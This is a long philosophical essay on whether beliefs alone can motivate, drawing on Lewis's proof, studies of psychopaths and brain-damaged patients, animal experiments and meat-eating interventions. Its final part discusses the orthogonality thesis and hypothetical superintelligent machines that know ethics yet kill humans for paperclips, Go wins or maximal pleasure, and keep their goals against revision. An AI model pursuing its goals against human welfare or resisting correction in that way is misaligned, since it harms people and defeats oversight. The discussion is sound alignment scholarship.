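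Causal decision theory gives another reason to doubt line 2. It measures an option by what it would cause, not by what it is evidence for. Agatha's death would be evidence of a healthy economy but would not cause one, so her heir should value it at only 1/2, which is also his credence that it would be good. If he learned that she was going to die, both figures would rise to 3/4, as the thesis requires. Williams shows that this does not solve the problem in every case. On the usual formulations of causal decision theory, the two measures agree when someone is already certain how everything depends causally on A, and Lewis's contradiction returns.

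### Facts, values and mixed news

The clerk's remark was odd evidence because it was partly about what the council will do and partly about what is good. Williams doubts that updating on such mixed evidence is always rational. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) develops a model in which each possibility combines a factual state with an evaluative state, and a person's credences about the two are independent. If the person learns only facts, their credences about what is good do not change, and the thesis survives.

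Bradley and List think that we have no reason to accept line 2 when facts and values are *not* independent. They imagine someone who is good at the high jump but poor at sprinting, and so hopes that jumping counts for more in judging an athlete. If the athlete learned that they would sprint well after all, they might hope that sprinting counts for more.

The model shows that Lewis was wrong to say that the thesis leads to contradiction in all but trivial cases, but it covers few everyday desires. For example, whether a new well would be good depends on whether the water there is clean, which is a factual question. If Ana learns that it is clean, P(G) will rise, so G is not purely evaluative. Bradley and List say that the least objectionable version of the thesis applies only to complete descriptions of the facts, which nobody ever has to choose between.

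### From belief to expectation

Another problem for the thesis, unrelated to updating, is that a yes-or-no statement that something is good leaves out how good it is. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends fall overboard. We are almost certain that saving the first would be good, so by the thesis we want this to a degree close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, but no credence can be greater than 1.

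Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this problem by saying that a rational person wants something to the degree of its expected goodness. This is the sum of each level of goodness the world might have multiplied by the probability of that level given that the thing happens. Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this account and that neither side needs the desire-as-belief thesis. They disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine the levels of goodness, as Humeans think.

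Broome's proposal is consistent with decision theory and allows a person's desires to result from their beliefs alone. However, Williams points out that, under this proposal, only beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes motivate people. Anti-Humeans usually want to say that a belief like "it would be good to give this money to charity" motivates people too.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

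Alex Gregory has recently defended a different version of the idea, on which wanting to do something is believing that you have a normative reason to do it. If you have lost your scarf and want to buy a new one, your desire is your belief that you have a reason to buy one.

Lewis's proof does not apply to Gregory's view as it stands, because the view doesn't say that the strength of a desire equals a credence. For example, Ana may be certain that she has a slight reason to dust her shelves and only fairly confident that she has a strong reason to see a doctor, but want to see the doctor much more. Gregory could say that a desire is as strong as the person expects the reason to be. But Lewis extended his argument to degrees of goodness, and it would presumably extend to the strength of reasons too. If Gregory said this, he would therefore need one of the replies above, such as Price's.

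Critics also object that people can believe they have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. Gregory can answer that a desire is a state that can motivate, even if it sometimes doesn't. On this view, Ana still wants to warn her neighbours when she is severely depressed. This is consistent, but it makes saying that someone has a desire less informative, since we could not infer that they feel any inclination to act. A more cautious version holds that every desire is a belief about reasons but that some beliefs about reasons are not desires. A Humean will then ask what the beliefs that are not desires lack.

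### Beliefs that only cause desires

May's view that moral beliefs sometimes produce desires does not conflict with the proof, because he treats the two as distinct states and doesn't claim that their strengths are equal. If the clerk's remark raises her credence that digging would be good but doesn't strengthen her desire for the well, May can say that the belief didn't produce a desire this time. Nagel can say the same, as can anyone else who claims only that beliefs can cause desires.

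People who believe in besires are more vulnerable to Lewis's proof, because they say that a single state is both the belief and the desire. Refusing to measure that state in numbers is not enough to avoid the problem. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, John Collins showed in 1988 that an all-or-nothing version of the thesis that desires are beliefs about what is good also conflicts with plausible rules for changing one's mind.

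Lewis's numerical proof gives no result when a person is certain that an act is good. If Ana is certain that warning her neighbours would be good, then P(G) is 1. As long as she thinks there is some chance that she will warn them, P(G given A) is also 1, and no Bayesian update can make them differ. The proof is therefore consistent with the claim that a rational person who is certain that an act is good will want to do it.

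## Evidence from patients, offenders, animals and students

Lewis's proof was about perfectly rational people, but psychologists and neuroscientists study real people, who are not. Some philosophers think that some of these people judge an act to be right but feel no motivation to do it. Judgement internalists say that this cannot happen, or at least not to anyone who is healthy and rational. Other experiments, mostly on animals and students, bear on whether new information can give someone a new motive.

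Researchers can record what people say and do, but they have to infer what people believe and want. If a man says that stealing is wrong and then steals, he may have been lying, or he may have felt some reluctance and stolen anyway. An internalist can accept either explanation. A good counterexample therefore needs evidence that he meant what he said and also that he felt no reluctance at all, which is much harder to show.

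### Patients with damage to the frontal lobes

In 1985 the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, EVR, who had lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex when surgeons removed a tumour. This region is at the bottom of the frontal lobes, near the middle. EVR still did very well on intelligence tests, but he put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt, lost one job after another and divorced twice. He could spend hours comparing the menus, seating and atmosphere of several restaurants and still be unable to choose where to eat.

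Neurologists call this condition "acquired sociopathy". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), such patients typically score high on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning. In these tests, people say, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and are scored on their reasons. Yet moral scenes cause little change in how well the patients' skin conducts electricity. Conductance normally rises with emotion because we sweat slightly.

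Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational*, called these patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism. She argued from the published cases and ran no experiment herself. She thinks the patients show that internalism is false, unless internalists weaken their claim to allow for them, in which case it is no longer interesting.

Kennett and Fine defended internalism against Roskies in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) attributes to them the objections that patients with this brain damage may lack moral concepts, may use moral words only to report what others call right, or may be motivated after all.

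EVR very probably had moral concepts, since he had grown up with a healthy brain and nothing suggests that the operation erased what he knew. By contrast, in 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues, including Damasio, described two adults who had suffered such damage before they were sixteen months old and had never learned to reason normally about moral questions. Roskies infers that we need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. She draws a comparison with patients with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of events but still remember their earlier lives, and nobody denies that they really believe those old memories.

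The suggestion that the patients are motivated after all is more promising. Weak sweating in response to a picture shows that someone is not very upset by it, but people often do what they feel obliged to do without sweating. EVR presumably wanted dinner but had trouble choosing a restaurant, which suggests that he had difficulty turning *any* preference into a decision. After listing many possible responses to a social problem in one of Damasio's tests, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. If he never reached a judgement about what he ought to do, his motives can't have failed to match it.

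### Can a patient be wrong about his own beliefs?

The philosopher Michael Cholbi agreed with Roskies that the patients make moral judgements, understand them, reason well about them and are not moved by them, but he doubted that they *believe* what they say. Perhaps they only reason hypothetically. A patient might accept that if it is wrong to enslave people then it is wrong to sell them, without believing that enslaving people is wrong.

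This explanation can't be complete, because patients answer questions such as "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" as other people do, and nobody can answer that question from an "if" statement alone. Cholbi could say that the patients merely *suppose* that slavery is wrong, but he would then have to explain how a brain injury turned an old belief into a supposition without changing any of the ways the patient uses it in reasoning.

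Cholbi also argued that the patients are poor at telling what other people believe, and so are unreliable about their own beliefs. He assumed that people can justifiably attribute a belief to themselves only if they can justifiably attribute it to others. Roskies replied that Fermat could tell that he believed his last theorem, though he would have had no justification for thinking anyone else did.

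Cholbi's remaining argument is that people with a given belief characteristically behave in certain ways, and these patients don't. If "characteristically" means "always", he has assumed the internalism that their cases were supposed to test. If it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions. Roskies seems right about this. She makes it very plausible that the patients have moral beliefs, but her case that those beliefs leave them completely unmoved is weaker.

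Their moral judgements are also abnormal in some respects. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with this kind of damage and found them unusually willing to approve of harming one person directly to save several. This weakens the assumption that the injury changed only their motives. It doesn't show that they lack moral beliefs, since many utilitarians would give the same answers.

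### Whether psychopathic offenders know right from wrong

Psychopaths seem to be better candidates for the amoralist than EVR, who was more confused than callous. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy by using interviews and official records to score a person on a checklist of traits such as callousness, lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. The question for internalists is whether people who score high make moral judgements.

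In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, using a test designed for children. Most three-year-olds will agree that it's all right to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but not that it's all right to hit someone if the teacher allows it. The psychopaths drew this distinction less well than the other offenders. Oddly, they treated rules about talking like rules about hitting, so that breaking them was wrong whatever the teacher said. Levy (2013) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair thought these men condemned everything because they wanted to look reformed. Others have wondered whether psychopaths see all rules as moral rules.

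Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tried to design a test in which prisoners could not look reformed by condemning everything. They gave 109 prisoners a list of misdeeds, told them that half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, and asked them to pick out that half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the prisoners chose, but some components of the score did, as did intelligence. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

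Levy thinks the new instructions changed the task. Blair had asked the men what they thought, while Aharoni's prisoners had to work out what most people think. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will call wrong without agreeing about any of them. Telling the prisoners that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also gave them a hint. Levy finds it unsurprising that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, and he points out that those who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did worse. His objection is a good one, but it shows only that the prisoners could have passed the test without moral beliefs of their own, not that they lacked them.

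*Beyond Trolleyology* reports a study designed to separate these two kinds of judgement. Researchers gave moral dilemmas to American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits. They asked some whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The participants were members of the public, not convicted offenders, so the differences may be larger or smaller among prisoners.

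### "They know, but they don't care"

In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser published the best-known evidence that psychopaths are amoralists. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 non-psychopathic offenders, and 35 healthy men. In seven dilemmas the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was direct, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups approved of direct harm less often than of indirect harm, and the groups did not differ significantly. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand moral principles but do not care about them (summarised in Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*).

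The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, but with only 14 psychopaths, it could easily have missed a moderate difference between them and the other groups. The psychopaths were more willing to cause direct harm in eight of the eleven dilemmas in which the harm would help other people, though the answers varied too much for this to mean anything by itself. The researchers inferred that the men did not care from their diagnoses, their crimes and a stress test in which their hormone levels hardly rose. They did not measure how much the men wanted to act on their answers.

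The question the men answered for each dilemma, "Would you do it?", is also a problem, because a person can know that he would do something while thinking it wrong. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues asked 102 French students both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice one person to save several, but not more likely to call it acceptable. Externalists expect this sort of gap between judgement and choice. But these were students with somewhat higher scores on a questionnaire, and a student who would push the man off the bridge might still hate the idea.

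Not every study has found that psychopaths make normal moral judgements. Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2012 that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to approve of indirect harm, and that those with little anxiety were also more willing to approve of direct harm. To make sense of the conflicting results, Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas, meaning answers that favour saving the greater number, and of 0.10 with less advanced moral reasoning on tests like Kohlberg's. It therefore accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Even the small difference on dilemmas is not clearly a sign of moral ignorance, since the unusual answers are the ones that save more people.

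Most psychopaths can therefore probably give ordinary answers to moral questions. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, goes further and doubts that there is any separate capacity for moral judgement that they could lack. He points out that researchers have blamed a range of brain areas. One review of brain scans found reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, but a later review that included many of the same studies did not.

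### Three readings of the same offender

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths make moral judgements. Suppose a prisoner says that it was wrong to rob an old woman, but shows no sign of regret. Externalists can take this as a sincere moral judgement that does not move him. Smith, an internalist, holds that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements, at least not as other people do. Sackris reports that Victor Kumar takes a middle position, that psychopaths make only "proto moral judgments". On Kumar's view, their capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, so they are poor counterexamples to internalism, but internalism is also a poor explanation of what is wrong with them.

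An internalist who calls the prisoner's judgement insincere only because it doesn't move him protects the theory by relabelling the evidence. Levy avoids this. He thinks that many psychopaths lack moral beliefs about harm because he predicts that they would deny that some of these rules are binding on them, if they were asked the right questions and had nothing to gain from seeming reformed. Researchers could test this prediction without first deciding whether moral beliefs must motivate.

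We also shouldn't infer from a crime that the criminal had no motive to refrain. *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it* (Dolan, 2025) reports on research in which people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to punish unfair behaviour, especially when doing so would cost them money. The researchers attributed this more to self-interest than to a failure to notice injustice. If cost makes a difference, perhaps these people have some wish to see unfairness punished, but a stronger wish to keep their money. Their behaviour is therefore compatible with an internalism that claims only that moral judgements provide *some* motivation.

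### What ordinary people say about the unmoved

Since internalists usually claim that motivation is part of our concept of a moral judgement, some philosophers have asked people how they use that concept. For a paper published in 2002, Shaun Nichols asked students about a psychopathic criminal called John, who has killed people for their money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care whether he does wrong. Most of the students said that John really understood that hurting others is morally wrong.

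Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues tried to repeat this survey and got quite different results. They reported in 2015 that people are more willing to say that an unmoved person *understands* that something is wrong than that the person *believes* it is wrong. The answers to their later surveys, which they designed to avoid problems with Nichols's questions, suggested that most people have a concept of moral belief that requires some motivation. But Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund had found in 2013 that laypeople's answers gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism.

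The difference between "understands" and "believes" is puzzling, because anyone who understands that the well is poisoned presumably believes that it is. Perhaps the students took "John understands that it's wrong" to mean "John knows what people mean when they call it wrong", as Levy's anthropologist also does. Or perhaps they took "John believes it's wrong" to mean "John is against it". Either way, the answers depend heavily on small choices of wording, so it would be rash to base a theory of moral judgement on them.

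### Could any result settle a claim about concepts?

Many philosophers think that internalism can't be tested in this way. Sander quotes Smith as calling it an "a priori constraint on what is to count as a moral judgment". On this view, no study could find a person who makes moral judgements and is unmoved by them, just as no survey could find a married bachelor.

But whatever is necessarily so is also actually so, so a single real person who judged and was not moved would refute the strong claim that everyone who judges is moved. It is hard to get both sides to agree that such a person has been found. Nobody doubts that bachelors are unmarried, so we can dismiss a supposed exception without looking into it. Internalism is in dispute, so its defenders can't dismiss EVR that way. They need to point to something besides the motive that is missing from his judgement, and they become harder to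 believe each time researchers look for the missing element and don't find it.

No experiment could *prove* internalism, either. If every person tested felt some pull towards what they judged right, an externalist could say that human beings happen to be like that. Hume made much the same point against the rationalists when he said that we can learn what influences a mind only from experience.

The evidence is weaker against the more cautious version, which says that people who judge an act right are either motivated to do it or practically irrational. EVR made disastrous decisions about money and could not choose a restaurant, so we have good reason to call him practically irrational whatever we think about his morals. To refute this version, researchers would need to find someone who makes sincere moral judgements and is completely indifferent to them, but otherwise plans sensibly and follows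 through. None of the patients or offenders in these studies clearly fits this description.

### Mice that know where the food is

All this evidence is about whether a judgement can fail to motivate. There is less evidence about whether a belief can create a new motive. Some philosophers have looked for such evidence in the brain's reward system, which seems to be necessary for normal motivation and is also involved in pleasure and in learning what to pursue. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that actions that bypass this system tend to be habits, the tics of Tourette's syndrome and the like, which are poor models of moral behaviour. This seems to support the Humean theory.

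In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter described mice they had genetically altered so that the relevant nerve cells could not make dopamine, a chemical messenger on which the reward system depends. The young mice seemed healthy at first, but after a couple of weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating and drinking. They starved unless the researchers gave them L-dopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine. Yet they could still eat when someone put food into their mouths, and later experiments showed that they still preferred sweetened water to plain.

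In 2005, Palmiter and other colleagues tested whether the mice didn't know how to find food, using a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They gave some of the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore but did not restore their dopamine. These mice didn't go after the food as normal mice do, but when they later received L-dopa, their behaviour showed that they had already learned where it was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

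So a mouse can have information about food, enjoy food and be close to starving, and still not go to get it. This fits the motivation reading well, as far as plain facts are concerned. But the mice may have wanted food and been unable to act on that desire. The same may be true of Ana when she is too depressed to warn anyone.

May can accept the result, since he agrees that people need a desire to act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames the issue as whether the desire must always exist before the moral belief. Studies of mice cannot settle this, since there is no reason to think mice believe they ought to do anything.

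### Rats and the taste of salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) found a motive in rats that seemed to arise instantly. The rats received a squirt of sugar solution in the mouth whenever one lever came out of the cage wall, and a squirt of water far saltier than the sea whenever another did. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to shrink away from the salt lever.

The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt, a state these rats had never been in before. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it eagerly, as they had the sugar lever. They had only ever learned that this lever led to something disgusting, and no salt came out during the test, so they could not have discovered that salt now tasted good.

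This result fits the Humean view. The rats had the same information about the lever on both days, but it repelled them on the first day and attracted them on the next because they then needed salt. The experiment also shows that an animal can be drawn to something it has never wanted or found pleasant. This counts against the view that we acquire a new desire only by learning that its object serves an old one. It does not count against Sinhababu's principle, which is only about reasoning, because the rats' craving came from a chemical change in their bodies.

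To support the anti-Humean view, an experiment would have to keep a person's body and existing desires the same, change only their beliefs, and then look for a new motive. This is roughly what happens when a teacher tries to convince a class of something.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to read an article about either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. The students could also watch a related video before discussing their topic in small groups for fifty minutes. Afterwards, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

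Unusually, the researchers used records of what students bought rather than students' own reports of their meals. They obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among those who had studied meat, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. Among those who had studied charity, it stayed at 52 per cent. The researchers also gave out food vouchers to measure what students chose, but too few students used them to show any effect.

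The same three researchers repeated the study with 730 other students, and this time showed a film with footage of factory farms to only half of them. Among students who took the class, meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent of larger purchases, while it stayed constant among those who did not. The film made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, though it may have made the drop in meat purchases larger. The second study is weaker evidence than the first, because it had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class and compared them with students who had not taken it. But it makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance.

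So an ordinary class can change what people do, not only what they say. This does not show that a new moral belief created a new motive. The students may already have cared about animals and learned from the article what chickens and pigs go through. On the Humean account, that would be enough to change what they bought. Some may have wanted to please a teaching assistant or fit in with their discussion group. The researchers said it was unclear which part of the teaching had made the difference.

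Even plainer information can have a similar effect. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave college students a fifty-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and people's health. Over the next three years, the share of meals they bought that contained meat was about 5.6 percentage points lower than among students who had not heard the talk. Most people probably care about their health without being told to, so the facts seem to have combined with existing desires.

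Such successes are not typical. In 2025 Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur combined 41 randomised studies of ways to get people to eat fewer animal products, with about 87,000 participants, and found an average effect of only 0.07 standard deviations. Professional ethicists' behaviour is not much easier to change. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, published in 2014, 60 per cent of ethics professors rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not clearly lower than the figure for the other professors.

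Humeans argue from such cases that beliefs alone don't motivate. If they did, people with the same moral beliefs would be motivated in the same way, and plainly they aren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply that these people may differ in other beliefs, or that some of them may have stronger opposing motives. For example, an ethicist who orders a steak may feel guilty about it. Receipts and questionnaires about dinner can show which motive was stronger, but not whether there was a weaker one.

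A better test would compare ways of changing people's minds. In 2024 Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and May published four experiments on giving to charity. Some participants read a philosophical argument for giving, and others a story about a child whose life donations had improved. In three of the experiments, participants had a small chance of winning ten dollars and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the story promised about a dollar more on average than those who read an unrelated text or a plain description of charities, while the argument had a less consistent effect. Sinhababu would expect this, because he thinks vivid images strengthen desires people already have. But the story also improved people's attitudes towards giving, so it may have moved some of them by convincing them.

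## Whether a highly intelligent machine would be moved by what it knows

The students in these experiments cared about many things before they read about factory farms. A machine might start out caring about nothing that people care about. If it then learned everything there is to know, including what is right and wrong, would it begin to do what is right?

If moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it, then perhaps people only need to make machines knowledgeable enough for them to behave well. But if even moral facts cannot motivate by themselves, a machine could know more about ethics than any human and still do terrible things.

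### What moral knowledge would have to do

In 2021, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon took the hopeful view that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would see that it is wrong to kill everybody for the sake of paperclips, and would change its goal. Häggström (2021) explains their reasoning in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. They start from a common definition of superintelligence, on which it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and they count ethics as one of those domains.

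Häggström, a mathematician, thinks this requires three things to be true:

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Knowing them compels such an agent to act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but doesn't rule it out. Moral facts alone are not enough to stop a machine from doing wrong. If "bad" means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", a machine whose only goal is to win at Go can easily work out that killing all humans would be bad, and kill them anyway if that helps it win. Even if the Commandments are the objective moral truth, this changes the outcome only if moral truth motivates those who know it.

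The claim that moral knowledge *compels* action is much stronger than judgement internalism, which requires only some pull towards acting. A machine with a slight reluctance to kill and an enormous desire to win at Go would meet most internalists' requirement and still kill us to win. We could call it practically irrational, but it would still be dangerous if it planned well.

It also matters that the machine gets its ethics right, since false moral beliefs can move people as strongly as true ones. Even the whole Tall Order might not save humanity. Häggström recalls a possibility discussed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014, that the true morality requires us to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be the best design. Bostrom suggested a compromise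 in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the universe is used to produce pleasure, but a machine compelled by moral truth would presumably not agree to it.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

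The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal that is not too complex to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that, for some such goal, no society could ever build an efficient machine to pursue it, even with a million years and vast resources. They must also believe that a human society highly motivated to achieve the goal could not pursue it efficiently.

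That does sound incredible, but a critic could reply that such a society would pursue a pointless goal only as a means, say for money or under threat. *Orthogonality*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds with the example of somebody who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family and becomes extremely good at making them. Whatever calculations this person uses to make more cubes, another mind could do the same ones and act on the results directly, with no family to feed. Such a mind "could ace a written exam on ethics" and go on making cubes.

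Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation, on which belief never motivates without desire, would support his thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Someone might object that sufficient intelligence brings certain beliefs, and that these beliefs bring certain motives. If the Humean theory is true, the beliefs can't produce those motives by themselves. But Bostrom thinks there are three ways his thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false.

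An agent might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs made it want. This is consistent with May's view that moral beliefs sometimes produce desires, but not with the view that moral knowledge always prevails.

Alternatively, an agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning. A machine might likewise outwit people while lacking some faculty they need to grasp moral facts fully.

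Finally, a machine's mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire. If someone could build such a machine to pursue any given goal, its existence would be compatible with the thesis that human beliefs can motivate. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes a less extreme case, an AI that commits itself to a course of action for moral reasons without any desires or feelings. Smith would probably count this commitment as a desire, since it is a state that the world is supposed to fit. Whether such minds would be exceptions to the Humean theory therefore depends partly on how "desire" is defined.

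Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible. He adds that it doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal. Armstrong thinks that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that they cannot rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

### If moral truths did motivate

Suppose moral truths motivate everyone who knows them. Some critics think this would rule out far more combinations of intelligence and goals than Bostrom suggests. A machine that set out to turn people into paperclips would have to predict how they would resist. That would depend partly on their morals, so the machine would have to learn about those. If human morals reflect the moral truth, the machine would learn that truth too and stop wanting to harm anyone. This would rule out exactly the machines people worry about, which combine great intelligence with a goal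 that is disastrous for us.

The weak point is the step from knowing people's moral views to knowing moral truths. To predict what an inquisitor will do, a machine must know that he thinks heretics ought to burn, but it need not agree with him. A machine might also act where nobody would notice, or be so powerful that it need not predict how people would respond.

Other critics point out that a machine able to overpower humanity would surely understand calculus and accept the theory of evolution, and they ask why ethics should be the one subject it can't master. This is a fair challenge to the idea that a machine could become superintelligent without learning the moral facts, if there are any. But it doesn't show that the machine would care about those facts, because it might know that it ought to spare us in the same way that it knows calculus, without being moved to act on it.

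Häggström explains why a machine that reconsiders its goal might still keep it. A paperclip maximizer that considers switching to preserving ecosystems would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, switching is nearly always worse. He imagines an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximizer unless it switches, and offers it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer would then switch in order to get more paperclips.

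Häggström admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular. He assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal that always supplies the standard, which anyone who believes in self-motivating moral truths will deny. He also describes an intermediate view, which he takes from Armstrong. A machine that revises its goals could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but on only one if the Tall Order is true. On the intermediate view, such machines might settle on one of a few goals, and designers would have to make sure that a machine started out close enough to a good one.

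If philosophical arguments can move a machine, they may also move it in the wrong direction. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that cast doubt on our moral beliefs by tracing them to natural selection. These arguments imply that human values should change drastically, so a machine that accepted one might abandon the values its designers gave it.

### Two planners with the same predictions

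A machine could know what people value and not act on it. Suppose two planning programs can each run the pump on a poisoned well, and they agree about everything that will happen.

| Action | Villagers who fall ill | Litres delivered | How much the villagers would value the result (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the well and bring water by cart | 0 | 2,000 | 9 |
| Filter the water slowly | 5 | 6,000 | 6 |
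| Pump at full speed | 80 | 10,000 | 0 |

The first planner scores each action by the villagers' satisfaction, shown in the last column, and closes the well. The second scores each action by the litres delivered and pumps at full speed. If Ana asks which result the villagers would like best, both planners answer correctly. A *represented goal* is one that a system can describe or use to make predictions, whether or not the system pursues it. An *operative goal* is one that helps determine what the system does. The villagers' satisfaction is a represented goal for both planners but an operative goal only for the first.

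More knowledge would not make the planners choose by the same standard. If the second planner learns that pumping will make 200 people ill, its choice stays the same. If it learns that the pump, run at full speed, will break after delivering 1,000 litres, it will filter the water instead, because that now delivers the most. Even if we add a column for which action the planner ought to take, the planner can fill it in correctly and still choose the action that delivers the most water.

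A judgement internalist may reasonably object that filling in a column is not the same as judging that one ought to do something. The example doesn't refute May or McDowell. It shows only that someone could build a system that predicts what people value and doesn't act on it, because the scoring rule is separate from the predictions. The textbook rational agent likewise maximises a "utility function" that scores outcomes, and Armstrong points out that we can replace this function without changing how the agent plans. But he notes that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings don't seem to have a separate function of this kind.

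### Byrnes's model of the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the human brain contains a somewhat similar division. In his model, one part of the brain produces thoughts about what is happening, what might happen and what one might do. Another part assigns each thought a positive or negative number, which he calls its valence. If someone lying in bed thinks of getting up and the valence is positive, the thought stays and the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, another thought replaces it. The part that makes predictions can represent getting up and staying in bed equally well, so its predictions alone do not determine what the person does.

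According to Byrnes, valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and food good when we are hungry. Learning then spreads it from one idea to another, so that someone who has burned a hand on a stove dislikes the thought of touching the stove. This is close to Hume's account of how aversion spreads from a pain to its causes. In Byrnes's model, moral thinking works the same way. The thought of a suffering child moves us because it has a strong negative valence, and we would feel no inclination to help if it had none.

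This hypothesis about the brain is strongly Humean, since it traces every motive back to drives that no reasoning produced. If it is right, a machine with a similar design but different innate drives could share all our beliefs about the world and still want quite different things.

Byrnes also calls valence the basis of everything normative in the brain, including every thought about what ought to be so. This may explain why people make such judgements and act on them, but it doesn't show which are true. For a smoker who wants to quit, the thought of a cigarette has a positive valence, while the thought of *wanting* one has a negative valence. The model can explain why he sometimes smokes and sometimes resists, but it doesn't follow that he ought to do whatever has the higher valence at the time.

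So the model answers the question about motivation but not the one about obligation. Byrnes says that if moral truth exists independently of human drives, it would be a happy coincidence if our deliberation led us to it. This casts doubt on Häggström's condition that intelligent agents can discover the moral facts, but not on whether such facts exist.

### Values learned together with knowledge

Language models acquire their abilities by learning to predict human writing, and nobody writes a separate list of goals for them at that stage. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that they therefore learn human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. If a model has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to add "evil" than "a type of motor sport".

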